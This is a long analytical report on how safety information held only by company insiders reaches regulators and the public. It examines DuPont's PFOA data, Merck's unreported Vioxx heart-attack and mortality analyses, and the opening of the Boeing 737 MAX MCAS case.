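# Safety information that only insiders hold, judged from past corporate disclosure cases

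## What counts as safety information that only insiders hold

Companies that make drugs, chemicals, aircraft or software usually know more about the dangers of their products than regulators, researchers and customers do. In 1981 the chemical company DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. The company had used the compound in connection with Teflon products since 1951. The US Environmental Protection Agency learned of the evidence only in March 2001, when the lawyer Robert Bilott sent it copies of documents he had obtained from DuPont through litigation (EPA, 2013).

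The DuPont data came out because a lawsuit gave an outsider the right to ask for it. EPA's account mentions no DuPont employee who decided to speak. How typical this is, and whether it will hold for the companies that now train AI models, depends on a few distinctions that people tend to blur.

### Insiders and what they hold

In this report, an insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's non-public records, systems or decisions. This includes engineers and executives, and also the staff of regulators, because regulators often hold data that the public cannot see. According to *The Big Data Regulator Rebooted*, later independent research found signs of the risks of Merck's painkiller Vioxx in data that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had held for nearly three and a half years before the drug left the market. *Access to Pharmaceutical Data at the FDA* reports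 that the agency also had twelve months of trial data on another painkiller, Celebrex, and never let the company claim that the drug reduced ulcers, while a published study helped to build a massive market for it.

Insider-held information is a safety-relevant fact that a competent outsider could not have learned at the time from lawful access to public material. "At the time" matters because hindsight makes many facts look easy to find. Public material includes publications, any product the public can buy, and the river downstream of a factory.

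### Holding a fact is not the same as controlling it

The phrase "only insiders knew" can imply both that only insiders hold a fact and that the fact can surface only if an insider chooses to reveal it. Only insiders held DuPont's results from 1981, but the results could surface without an insider choosing to reveal them, because they existed on paper and a court can make a company hand over documents.

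Inside information usually comes out through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents. In US federal courts, under the rule reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 26*, discovery covers any matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged (confidential talk between a client and a lawyer is the standard example). Each side must also hand over some material without being asked, but according to *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, this includes only material that it may use to support its own case. So a damaging memo generally comes out because the other side asks for it.

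*Discovery as Regulation* likens discovery to the subpoena power that lets an agency such as EPA demand records by legal order. It argues that plaintiffs need tools like a regulator's because Congress has left them to enforce many important statutes. Many lawyers and judges think discovery costs too much. Federal judge Thomas Hardiman joked that if he had absolute power, he would abolish it in cases worth less than $500,000.

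In *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks* (2007), Kesselheim and Avorn reviewed eight drugs that had recently ended up in court and concluded that litigation had brought out new data on adverse events in every case. They called lawyers and their clients "drug safety researchers of last resort". Their sample includes only drugs that had already prompted lawsuits or investigations, so it can't be used to estimate how many hidden risks never reach a courtroom.

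Discovery requires a lawsuit, and a lawsuit requires someone who already suspects harm. Even then, the public may learn nothing. When Eli Lilly settled more than 8,000 suits over its antipsychotic olanzapine (Zyprexa) for $690 million in 2005, the terms barred public disclosure of the documents produced in discovery, including data on how often patients suffered the side effects at issue. The documents that did become public came from other litigation at the time. Where there is no suit and no document, or where a settlement keeps the documents secret, the information may come out only if an insider chooses to disclose it.

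### A test in three steps

For any given fact about a danger, it helps to ask these in order:

1. Could outsiders have measured it, using a product they bought, a water sample or a public website?
2. If not, could they have inferred it from public data?
3. If not, did it exist only in internal records, or in the memories of the people involved?

A fact is insider-held if the answer at the third step is yes. If the answer is no at all three steps, nobody knew the fact, which is a different problem that disclosure would not have fixed.

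The DuPont case shows that outsiders' ability to measure a hazard is a matter of degree. In 1987, 1988 and 1991, DuPont's own sampling showed that drinking water in homes near its West Virginia plant exceeded the company's guideline for community exposure, which was one part per billion. Residents could collect their own tap water, but they would have had to know which compound to look for. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) distinguishes several degrees of this advantage. A company may have direct results from its own research, circumstantial knowledge from running the process, or merely an "inside track" on what to sample and where. Outsiders seem to have been able in principle to measure the contamination, though not easily, but not DuPont's knowledge of it, so whether each was information that only insiders held has to be judged separately.

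Public data can show that a risk exists without showing how large it is. Published studies had linked olanzapine to weight gain and diabetes before patients began a series of lawsuits in early 2003, but the data on actual rates were in Lilly's files. A published figure can also obscure the size of a risk. Kesselheim and Avorn recount that when liver enzymes rose in early testing of the diabetes drug troglitazone (Rezulin), the company at first described the rises only as more than threefold. Some of those patients' enzymes had reached more than twenty times the normal level, which readers could not have worked out from the reported figure.

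Some safety facts were never recorded. Wagner points out that once a finding is in the files, an opponent can demand it and a law may oblige the company to report it, so a manufacturer with no specific duty to do the research is better off not knowing. While Bayer was selling cerivastatin (Baycol), a cholesterol drug later tied to 31 deaths, a company official wrote in a memo that if the FDA asked for bad news, Bayer would have to give it, but "if we don't have it, we can't give it to them". Bayer had received reports suggesting that the drug carried a tenfold greater risk of severe muscle breakdown than similar drugs, but it had not processed all of them, which left the unprocessed reports somewhere between secret and unknown.

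### Five kinds of information

The facts that pass the test as insider-held are of different sorts, and the differences affect who could ever find them.

- Results not reported. GlaxoSmithKline failed to make public trial data showing an increased risk of suicide in adolescents on its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil); Merck's unreported Vioxx analyses are the more famous instance.
- Design and test facts. Tobacco companies' papers suggest they learned that traces of ammonia make cigarettes more addictive, which outside researchers had not even hypothesised; the Boeing 737 MAX test results that its regulator did not see belong here too.
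- Measurements that need the operator's data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put at 0.15% the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and Facebook's internal research on its users drew on the same kind of access.
- Incidents and near misses that leave no outside trace. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, a foretaste of the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.
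- Who was warned, and what was decided. The FDA spent five years negotiating with the maker of cisapride (Propulsid), a stomach drug with potentially fatal effects on the heart, over what the label should say, and outsiders learned of it from documents obtained in litigation.

An outsider with enough money can rerun a drug trial or take a product apart, but nobody outside OpenAI can go back and count what ChatGPT's users typed in a given week of 2025, and nobody can repeat a past meeting. The operator's measurements are also hard to check after publication, because readers get the estimate and the caveats but not the conversations. OpenAI published its figure voluntarily and warned that such conversations are rare enough for small differences in method to change the number a lot. Its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

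### Routes out

Voluntary insider disclosure means that an insider passes information to a regulator, legislature, journalist or the public without being compelled to. The familiar example is a whistleblower, who works or has worked for an organisation and reports wrongdoing or danger inside it to people who may be able to act.

Compelled disclosure happens when a court, legislature, prosecutor or regulator demands the information. Examples include discovery in lawsuits and the New York attorney general's case over paroxetine, after which the manufacturer released its trial data.

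Mandatory reporting requires companies to disclose certain information without being asked. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical manufacturer must immediately inform EPA when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance presents a substantial risk. But the company makes the first judgement about whether a risk is substantial, and an agency cannot easily punish a company for withholding information the agency does not know exists.

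An accident investigation starts from the harm and works backwards through wreckage, records and witnesses. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island found in this way that the reactor's manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had disregarded earlier warnings that operators needed clearer instructions, including the Davis-Besse incident. Investigators may well have the power to compel testimony, so this overlaps with compelled disclosure. It deserves its own heading because it usually begins only after an accident.

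Independent detection means that outsiders find the danger through their own measurement or analysis, and it can be partial. Wagner notes that officials who monitor the air outside a plant may show that its owner underreports pollution without being able to identify which source inside the plant is responsible.

There is no good count of how often safety information reaches the public by each route. The closest count concerns fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004, and found that no single type of actor accounted for more than a fifth of them. An earlier version of the study (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) credited employees with 19%, industry regulators with 16%, the media and auditors with 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission with 6%. I would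 not apply those percentages to safety, because fraud eventually affects a company's cash and gives auditors and investors something to find, whereas an undisclosed test result may never leave such a trace. The study is still a good reason not to assume that a whistleblower was behind every revelation, particularly as the employees in it seemed to end up clearly worse off for speaking up.

Companies can obstruct several of these routes by claiming that safety data are a trade secret. The U.S. Code (2021) defines a trade secret broadly, as business or technical information that the owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it. The FDA approved the painkiller valdecoxib (Bextra) for three of the four uses its maker had applied for, leaving out acute pain. At the maker's request, the agency then withheld the data from the pain trials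 as a trade secret, although doctors were widely expected to prescribe the drug for pain. The consumer group Public Citizen had to sue before the FDA released most of the safety information. According to Public Citizen, it showed that one of the agency's own medical officers had found an excess of serious adverse events, including deaths. The drug left the market a year later.

Facts that an employee has only memorised on the job may also count as trade secrets, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*.

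### Four questions for every case

What did people inside know, and when? What could outsiders see? How did the information come out? How did anyone check it?

EPA could date DuPont's knowledge of the placenta data to 15 June 1981. The disclosure lag is the time from the first documented internal knowledge of a danger to that knowledge reaching a stated audience. For the regulator, it was nearly twenty years. Over that period, EPA had data on PFOA passing from mother to fetus in laboratory animals but none in humans. In May 1997 it requested "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the plant's waste permit, and DuPont's reply a month later left out the 1981 results. The results emerged through discovery in a lawsuit, though accounts differ on which one. EPA refers to a class action over drinking water, while The Intercept traces the documents to a suit that Bilott filed in 1999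 for a farmer whose cows had died.

Checking an insider's claim usually depends on corroboration, which is supporting evidence independent of that insider. Lawsuits need corroboration too, because they can mislead. Kesselheim and Avorn cite Bendectin, a probably safe nausea drug that disappeared from the market after lawsuits based on flawed science blamed it for birth defects. In DuPont's case the evidence was the company's own record, so nobody had to take a witness's word that the data existed. The meaning of the data was still in dispute, and DuPont was ready to argue that they only confirmed animal results it had already submitted. That argument could have greatly affected the penalty. EPA calculated a theoretical maximum of $183.8 million if DuPont's silence had directly disrupted the agency's work on the risk, and about $6.1 million if a judge decided that EPA had not proved this disruption.

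## Merck's Vioxx trials and the analyses it did not report

EPA had no human evidence on PFOA in pregnancy until Bilott sent it some, but the FDA received extensive data on Merck's painkiller Vioxx. Cardiologists outside the company also published a warning three years before the drug left the market. Merck therefore kept only some of the information about Vioxx's dangers to itself, and identifying exactly which information takes some work.

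Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 eases pain and swelling, but COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so the older drugs can cause ulcers and bleeding. Merck developed rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, to block only COX-2. The FDA approved it in 1999, and by October 2000 rofecoxib and its rival celecoxib had US sales of more than $3 billion.

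The same mechanism gave doctors a reason to worry about the heart. Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol explained in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (2001) that the older drugs suppress both thromboxane, which makes blood platelets clump together, and prostacyclin, which keeps them apart and widens blood vessels. Selective COX-2 inhibitors suppress prostacyclin but not thromboxane. This may make clots more likely, and with them heart attacks and strokes.

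### The heart attacks missing from VIGOR

Merck tested the stomach benefit in the VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research) trial, which began in January 1999 and enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use, and half took naproxen. The rofecoxib group had fewer serious stomach problems but more heart attacks. In November 2000, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published results based on 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and 4 in the naproxen group, a relative risk of 4.25. The rofecoxib group had actually had 20 heart attacks, which makes the relative risk 5.

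Five years later the journal's editors published an expression of concern, a notice warning readers that a paper may be unreliable. In *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) pointed out that the three omitted heart attacks changed which patients seemed to be at risk. VIGOR's patients were not allowed aspirin, but about 4% of them had a history of heart disease or stroke and should have been taking it. All three omitted heart attacks were in patients without such a history, so leaving them out made the danger seem confined to people who should have been on aspirin. Among the other patients, including the three events changed the count from 9 heart attacks against 4 to 12 against 4. Neither comparison is statistically conclusive, but the article's claim of a difference between the two kinds of patient no longer held.

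The editors had known about the three heart attacks since 2001 and had assumed that they came too late for the authors to include. A Merck memorandum dated 5 July 2000, which lawyers had obtained by subpoena, changed their minds. It showed that at least two of the authors knew of the heart attacks four and a half months before publication, and at least two weeks before they submitted the first of two revisions. The editors also worked out from a computer diskette that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission.

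Merck replied that the heart attacks occurred after a cut-off date fixed in advance, and so did not belong in the primary analysis. Fixing the date in advance is reasonable because it prevents a company from choosing a cut-off that gives the result it wants after seeing the data. But this does not explain why the paper couldn't have mentioned the later events separately.

According to the timeline in CMAJ (2006), the Canadian Medical Association's journal, Merck reported the three extra heart attacks to the FDA on 2 August 2000, and the FDA posted a review with the full count of 20 on its website on 8 February 2001. Any reader could therefore have found the three heart attacks within seven months of the memorandum. James Wright, who had repeated the figure in print in 2002 and was by then an expert witness for five law firms suing Merck, found the journal's surprise "somewhat surprising".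 Only the fact that the authors had known about the heart attacks in time remained secret until the memorandum emerged in a lawsuit in November 2005.

### The deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

VIGOR had no placebo group, so its result could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. Merck favoured the second explanation. The obvious check was to compare rofecoxib with a placebo, and most of Merck's placebo-controlled data came from trials testing whether the drug could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. In *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), a briefing written for the FDA after the withdrawal, Merck presented interim results from these trials as evidence that rofecoxib did not promote clots. In the same trials, more patients died on rofecoxib than on placebo.

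Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, used documents that emerged in litigation to reconstruct what Merck knew about those deaths. Protocol 091 gave 692 people with possible or probable Alzheimer's disease either 25 mg of rofecoxib a day or a placebo for twelve months, and the drug did not slow their decline. Protocol 078 enrolled 1,457 people over 65 with mild cognitive impairment to test whether the drug would prevent Alzheimer's. Merck planned to follow them for two years but extended the trial to four because fewer people than expected were developing the disease. By the end, people on rofecoxib had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's more often than those on placebo. Merck stopped a third trial, protocol 126, in March 2001 because protocol 091 had shown no benefit. By then the trial had assigned 758 people to the drug or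 a placebo, and Merck never published its details.

On 8 April 2001, with protocol 091 finished and 078 still running, a Merck statistician summarised the deaths in an internal memorandum. In the two trials combined, 34 of 1,069 patients on rofecoxib had died, against 12 of 1,078 on placebo. After adjusting for age and sex, the statistician calculated a hazard ratio of 2.99, meaning that patients on rofecoxib were dying at about three times the rate of those on placebo. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 1.55 to 5.77. Each trial on its own also showed more deaths on rofecoxib.

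In July 2001, Merck sent the FDA a Safety Update Report but not the April analysis. The report gave different totals, with 29 deaths among 1,067 patients on rofecoxib and 17 among 1,075 on placebo. Merck concluded that its review of the deaths did not identify a specific increased risk.

The FDA noticed anyway that more patients had died on Vioxx than on placebo, a difference that would arise by chance less than 3% of the time if the drug had no effect. On 5 December 2001, it wrote to ask Merck whether the trials' institutional review boards and data and safety monitoring boards knew of the difference, and whether they had commented on the ethics of continuing protocol 078. An institutional review board is an ethics committee that approves research on people. A data and safety monitoring board is a group of experts who review results while a trial is running and can recommend stopping it.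 VIGOR had a monitoring board, which asked for a blinded review of cardiovascular events after an interim analysis showed too many of them in one group.

Merck answered that Protocol 078 had no safety monitoring board. Each study site had its own review board, but the company had not given those boards the mortality data because it did not believe there was a safety issue. It called the differences in deaths small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations".

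Merck's internal records make that answer hard to defend. For a meeting on 6 November 2001, a month before the FDA's letter, the company had circulated slides covering all three Alzheimer's trials. The slides gave a relative risk of death of 2.56 counting all deaths and 2.43 counting only deaths during treatment. Chance alone would produce differences at least that large about 0.1% and 1.5% of the time, respectively. Merck therefore already had two analyses pointing to excess deaths when it told the FDA that it saw no excess worth worrying about.

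Protocol 078 continued for about two more years. In 2002 participants were asked to consent again, to the extension, but nobody had told their review boards about the April analysis. During the extra follow-up, 20 more people died in the rofecoxib group and 12 in the placebo group. In 2003 Merck gave the FDA the full mortality data, without detailed analysis or comment. Psaty and Kronmal think a monitoring board would have stopped the trial early. They are judging with hindsight, but the drug was also failing at what the trial was meant to test, so a board would have had little reason to continue.

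### How the counting window changes the answer

The April and July figures describe the same two trials. They differ because of which deaths Merck counted.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the groups should be alike at the start. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps them alike by counting every death in the group to which the patient was assigned, even if the patient stopped taking the pills months earlier. An on-treatment analysis counts only deaths that occur while the patient is taking the drug or within a short period afterwards, typically 14 days.

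If a patient on rofecoxib develops heart trouble, stops the drug and dies five weeks later, an intention-to-treat analysis counts the death against rofecoxib, while an on-treatment analysis leaves it out. On-treatment analysis will therefore understate the harm if a drug causes sick patients to leave a trial or does damage that continues after they stop taking it. But when a drug is dangerous only while people are taking it, an on-treatment analysis may detect the danger sooner, because months of drug-free follow-up dilute the difference between groups. Psaty and Kronmal accept this, and recommend that companies always do the intention-to-treat analysis as well.

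The risk ratio is the share of patients who died on the drug divided by the share who died on placebo. On the internal figures it is 3.18% divided by 1.11%, or about 2.9. On the figures sent to the FDA it is 2.72% divided by 1.58%, or about 1.7. Breaking the totals down by trial shows where the difference came from:

| Trial and date of count | Deaths counted | Rofecoxib | Placebo | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
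| Protocol 091, April 2001 (internal) | 12-month study plus 14 days | 13 of 346 | 3 of 346 | 4.3 |
| Protocol 091, July 2001 (to FDA) | 12-month study plus 3 months | 14 of 346 | 8 of 346 | 1.8 |
| Protocol 078, April 2001 (internal) | All follow-up, on or off the drug | 21 of 723 | 9 of 732 | 2.4 |
| Protocol 078, July 2001 (to FDA) | On the drug plus 14 days | 15 of 721 | 9 of 729 | 1.7 |

Psaty and Kronmal describe the July figures as an on-treatment analysis. That fits protocol 078, where the shorter window removed six deaths from the rofecoxib group and none from the placebo group. In protocol 091, however, Merck used a longer window than before, which added one death on rofecoxib and five on placebo. The longer window lowered the combined ratio more than the shorter one did. If Merck had changed only the count for protocol 078, the ratio would have dropped from about 2.9 to about 2.35.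 The five extra placebo deaths account for most of the remaining drop.

Merck may have had an innocent reason for the longer window, because protocol 091 ended with a three-month phase to study what happened when patients came off the drug. But the company narrowed the window in one trial and widened it in the other, and both changes made the drug look safer. The July report did not clearly explain how Merck arrived at its counts. The plan for these trials had always called for intention-to-treat analysis of the safety data, so Merck could not say that the April memorandum used an unusual method.

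The full intention-to-treat count also has a weakness, which Merck pointed out in its 2005 briefing. In protocol 078, the company had follow-up after the drug for fewer than half the patients, and it had followed the rofecoxib patients longer, for a median of 29 weeks against 20 for the placebo patients. Longer follow-up allows more deaths to be recorded, which could explain part of the imbalance in deaths off the drug (17 in the rofecoxib group and 5 in the placebo group), though probably not all of it. BMJ's *Cardiovascular risk of rofecoxib persists after discontinuation* (2011) summarised a later analysis of the trial, which found 22 cardiovascular events off the drug in the rofecoxib group and 6 in the placebo group.

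The excess deaths on rofecoxib did not depend on the patients who had stopped treatment. By the end of the trials, Merck counted 36 deaths on rofecoxib and 19 on placebo among patients who died during treatment or from illnesses that began within 14 days of stopping. The rates were 2.1 and 1.0 deaths per 100 patient-years, a difference Merck itself called significant.

Merck disputed the cause of the excess deaths among patients on rofecoxib. It argued that patients had died of many different things, and that the numbers who suffered heart attacks, strokes and other clots were similar overall, with 42 on rofecoxib and 48 on placebo. Kronmal, who reanalysed Merck's data files, found that most of the excess was in deaths from heart disease, 21 against 6, while deaths from cancer were nearly equal. Merck also saw a pattern over time, which it attributed to chance. The rofecoxib patients had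 fewer clotting events than the placebo patients in the first 18 months, but after that, in protocol 078, they had 26 against 16.

### What outsiders could see

A university with enough money could in principle have measured the risk itself in a placebo-controlled trial, but it would have needed thousands of patients and several years. Insurance records were a cheaper source of evidence. In January 2002, Ray and colleagues published a study of Tennessee's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes. New users of rofecoxib at doses above 25 mg had nearly twice the rate of serious heart disease of people not taking this type of painkiller. That result was based on only 12 cases, and the study found no increase at lower doses. Other studies of this kind had conflicting results, partly because doctors tended to give the new drugs to older patients who were already at higher risk.

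Researchers outside Merck inferred a possible risk from the data available to them. In August 2001, Mukherjee and two fellow cardiologists at the Cleveland Clinic combined published trials with documents that companies had submitted to the FDA. In VIGOR, the risk of a serious clotting event was 2.38 times as high on rofecoxib as on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so the cardiologists compared its rofecoxib patients with 23,407 people who had received placebos in four aspirin trials. The heart attack rate was 0.74% a year on rofecoxib and 0.52% a year on placebo, which suggested that naproxen's benefits did not fully explain the difference in VIGOR.

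The comparison was shaky, as they admitted, because rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk of a heart attack. They asked for caution and new trials but did not call for a ban. A commentary on their article, *COX-2 Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Disease*, concluded that the risk was probably no greater than with most older drugs and that doctors had no reason to change their prescribing.

By 2001 outsiders could tell that rofecoxib might be dangerous, but they could not settle the argument about naproxen. The Alzheimer's trials would have helped, but outsiders saw only parts of the results. In November 2001, an article with five Merck employees among its authors pooled clotting events from 23 rofecoxib trials, including the Alzheimer's trials, but left out total deaths. From April 2002 the drug's label gave deaths from clotting events in the Alzheimer's trials, 8 on rofecoxib and 3 on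 placebo. The results of one of these trials, protocol 091, appeared in 2004, with 9 "non-drug related" deaths on rofecoxib and 2 on placebo. The results of another, protocol 078, appeared in 2005, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. Neither of these two articles included a statistical test of the deaths, and both described rofecoxib as well tolerated.

The insider-held part is what remains once one subtracts all this:

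| Fact | Documented inside Merck | Reached the FDA | Reached the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three more heart attacks in VIGOR | July 2000 | August 2000 | February 2001 |
| VIGOR authors knew of them before publication | July 2000 | No date known | November 2005 |
| Intention-to-treat analysis of the Alzheimer's deaths | April 2001 | 2003 (data only) | September 2005 |
| No safety monitoring board for protocol 078 | By December 2001 | In reply to the letter of December 2001 | By April 2008 |

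The FDA's staff, who also count as insiders, knew of an excess of deaths in 2001. They had enough of the death counts to ask a pointed question that December, but protocol 078 continued. This weakens Senator Charles Grassley's confident claim that the government would not have paid $1 billion for the drug if the FDA had known of the risk of death in 2001 instead of 2003. He made the claim in a 2008 letter to Merck, reproduced in the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley says new reports buttress effort for greater transparency from drug makers* (2008). The FDA did not have Merck's own finding that the excess was about threefold and unlikely to be due to chance, and that finding might or might not have led it to act.

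In 2009, Joseph Ross and colleagues tried to work out how early someone with all the data could have seen the risk to the heart. Litigation had given them patient-level records from 30 placebo-controlled trials with 20,152 participants, and they calculated what a pooled analysis would have shown at successive dates, counting deaths from any cause together with clotting events. By December 2000, the rate was 2.18 times as high on rofecoxib as on placebo, but there were so few events that the true figure could have been anywhere from slightly below 1 to nearly 6. By June 2001, the estimate had fallen to 1.35 and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. By April 2002, it was 1.39, and there was a 2% probability that so large a difference would arise by chance if the drug had no effect.

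These results support an alarm in 2001 and a fairly firm conclusion by the spring of 2002, more than two years before the withdrawal. They support the claim that Merck could have known in 2000 less clearly, because repeatedly testing accumulating data crosses the significance threshold by chance more often than the nominal 5% of the time. Merck told MDedge, a medical news site, that the methods were flawed, and all of the study's authors had at some point consulted for people suing the company.

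Another pooled analysis, *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, counted only heart attacks and compared rofecoxib with placebo, naproxen and other painkillers combined. It found a relative risk of 2.30 (range 1.22 to 4.33) by the end of 2000, with little evidence that the result depended on what rofecoxib was compared with. It also estimated that naproxen lowers heart attack risk by about 14%, far too little to explain the VIGOR result. If that is right, the evidence against the naproxen explanation was available earlier than Ross's figures alone suggest.

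### How the drug fell and the documents came out

Merck withdrew Vioxx (rofecoxib) on 30 September 2004 after its own trial linked the drug to heart attacks and strokes. The trial tested whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps in about 2,600 people. Of those taking the drug, 3.5% had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% on placebo, and the extra risk appeared after 18 months of daily use. Topol, one of the three cardiologists who had raised the alarm in 2001, complained in *Failing the Public Health* that the discovery came "only by happenstance", in a trial that excluded people with cardiovascular disease. Still, Merck announced the result and withdrew the drug without being forced to by a court or whistleblower.

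The internal documents came out through lawsuits. About 9,200 were pending against Merck by early 2006, according to CMAJ, and the company had to hand over its records in discovery. From 2005 to 2007, lawyers for patients retained Kronmal, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, as an expert witness, which gave him access to company documents and the raw data from the Alzheimer's trials.

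Much of what Kronmal saw was confidential, so discovery alone did not make the documents public. The April 2001 memorandum could appear in a medical journal because it had become an exhibit in a New Jersey trial, *Humeston v. Merck*, in September 2005. The November 2001 slides followed as an exhibit in February 2007. If Merck had settled that case on terms like Eli Lilly's, both might have stayed in the lawyers' files. Merck later settled most of the Vioxx lawsuits for nearly $5 billion, according to CNBC's *Drugmaker Merck Misrepresented Vioxx* (2008), but the documents were already public.

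Psaty and Kronmal credit no Merck employee with disclosing any of this. The statistician who wrote the April memorandum did the analysis that later mattered most, but as part of the job and for readers inside the company. The best-known insider in the case, David Graham, worked for the FDA and testified to the Senate about the drug's effects on the heart.

When the article appeared in April 2008, Merck said the criticisms of its conduct were "false, misleading" or lacked context. It said it had given the FDA complete mortality data from the Alzheimer's studies, and complained that the journal had relied on consultants hired by trial lawyers and given the company no chance to respond. Merck did give the FDA the complete data in 2003, but it did not explain in its statement why the intention-to-treat figures were missing in July 2001, when it had had them for three months.

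The complaint about Kronmal concerns work for plaintiffs' lawyers, who had paid for the original expert report and commented on it. Kronmal was still working on Vioxx cases in 2008. For the article, Psaty and Kronmal used only public documents and took no money from the lawyers, whose only involvement was to certify that the documents were public. Psaty had never worked for either side in the litigation but had testified at a critical Senate hearing in 2004.

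The main facts don't depend on trusting Kronmal. Merck's own statistician calculated the threefold excess. Kronmal's final count of deaths in the two trials, 57 on rofecoxib and 29 on placebo, equals the sum of the deaths on and off the drug in the briefing that Merck wrote for the FDA. Kronmal's side in the lawsuits might have influenced the classification of causes of death and the judgment of what a monitoring board would have done.

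### What trial registration changes

Medical journal editors and the US Congress responded to cases of selective reporting by requiring companies to register their trials. Registers are public, so outsiders can see when a company has run a trial and not reported it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration the standard for studies that its members publish. A federal law that took effect on 1 October 2007 requires companies to register all phase 2 to phase 4 trials of new drugs (those after the earliest safety tests) and to submit the findings to a public database.

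Under such a law, outsiders would have known about protocol 126 and would have had a good reason to ask for results that Merck never published. They could also have checked the journal articles on the other two trials against the database. The law would have done less about the April 2001 memorandum, because protocol 078 was still running and a results database is designed for finished trials. Interim results are for a monitoring board to act on, and protocol 078 had no board. Psaty and Kronmal wanted every large trial to have one, and wanted the register to include information about the board so that outsiders could see at once if there was none.

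Summary results also depend on how events are counted. Two tables of deaths from the same trial can both look honest yet give ratios of 2.9 and 1.7, and a reader who has only one table cannot reconstruct the other. Ross's team could run its own analyses because it had a record for every patient, obtained through the lawsuits. Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx* presented the team's method as a model that other researchers could follow under the FDA's new disclosure rules, but they could not repeat all of it with only summary tables.

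Enforcement was weak when the law began. In September 2007 the inspector general of the US health department reported that the FDA could not identify all the clinical trials under way, inspected few of them, and relied on companies to correct serious violations voluntarily. FDA inspectors tended to check the accuracy of data after a trial had ended, which would have been too late to protect the people in protocol 078.

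## Boeing's 737 MAX and the test results its regulator did not see

Merck had to report the deaths in its trials to the FDA, so the dispute was about how it counted them. Boeing was never required to give its regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a worrying test result on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board: Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual.

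The fullest account of what Boeing knew is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it and harshly criticized both Boeing and the FAA. They drew on roughly 600,000 pages of documents from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and other sources, and on about two dozen formal interviews. A reader can discount the staff's critical language and still use the dated emails and test records they quote, though the staff chose which ones to include.

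### How one sensor could push the nose down

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo. It fitted larger engines to the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737's existing engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so engineers mounted the larger ones higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high.

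The angle between the wing and the oncoming air is called the angle of attack. If it becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, adding thrust at a high angle of attack pitched the nose up even further. In a steep test turn that the FAA requires, pilots also felt the control column slacken when its resistance should have changed smoothly. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings. When these did not solve the problem, it added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked like this:

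1. A sensor on the side of the nose measures the angle of attack and sends it to the flight control computer.
2. If the angle is too high while the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS turns the horizontal stabiliser, the small movable wing at the tail.
3. The tail rises and the nose drops, without any command from the pilots.
4. If the sensor still shows a high angle, MCAS can do the same again, even after the pilots have corrected it.

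The MAX has two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic replaced the aircraft's left sensor with a refurbished one. On the next flight, the replacement gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cut-out switches, which cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had used the switches. A different crew flew the same aircraft the next day, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS activated four times in about six minutes.

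Boeing's first version of MCAS activated only when the aircraft had both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, the extra load felt in a steep turn, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test flights showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. A slow aircraft needs a larger stabiliser movement for the same effect, and it can stall without a high g-force. Boeing therefore raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed and dropped the g-force condition, so one bad sensor could trigger the stronger version.

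Two leaders of the MAX programme, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved this redesign in March 2016. According to the House committee, Boeing did not then re-evaluate the system or analyse what would happen if one or more components failed. Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that he had not known when he approved the change that MCAS used a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Other people at Boeing knew both things, so some of the information that never reached the FAA had not reached the top of the MAX programme either.

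### Boeing employees who did the FAA's work

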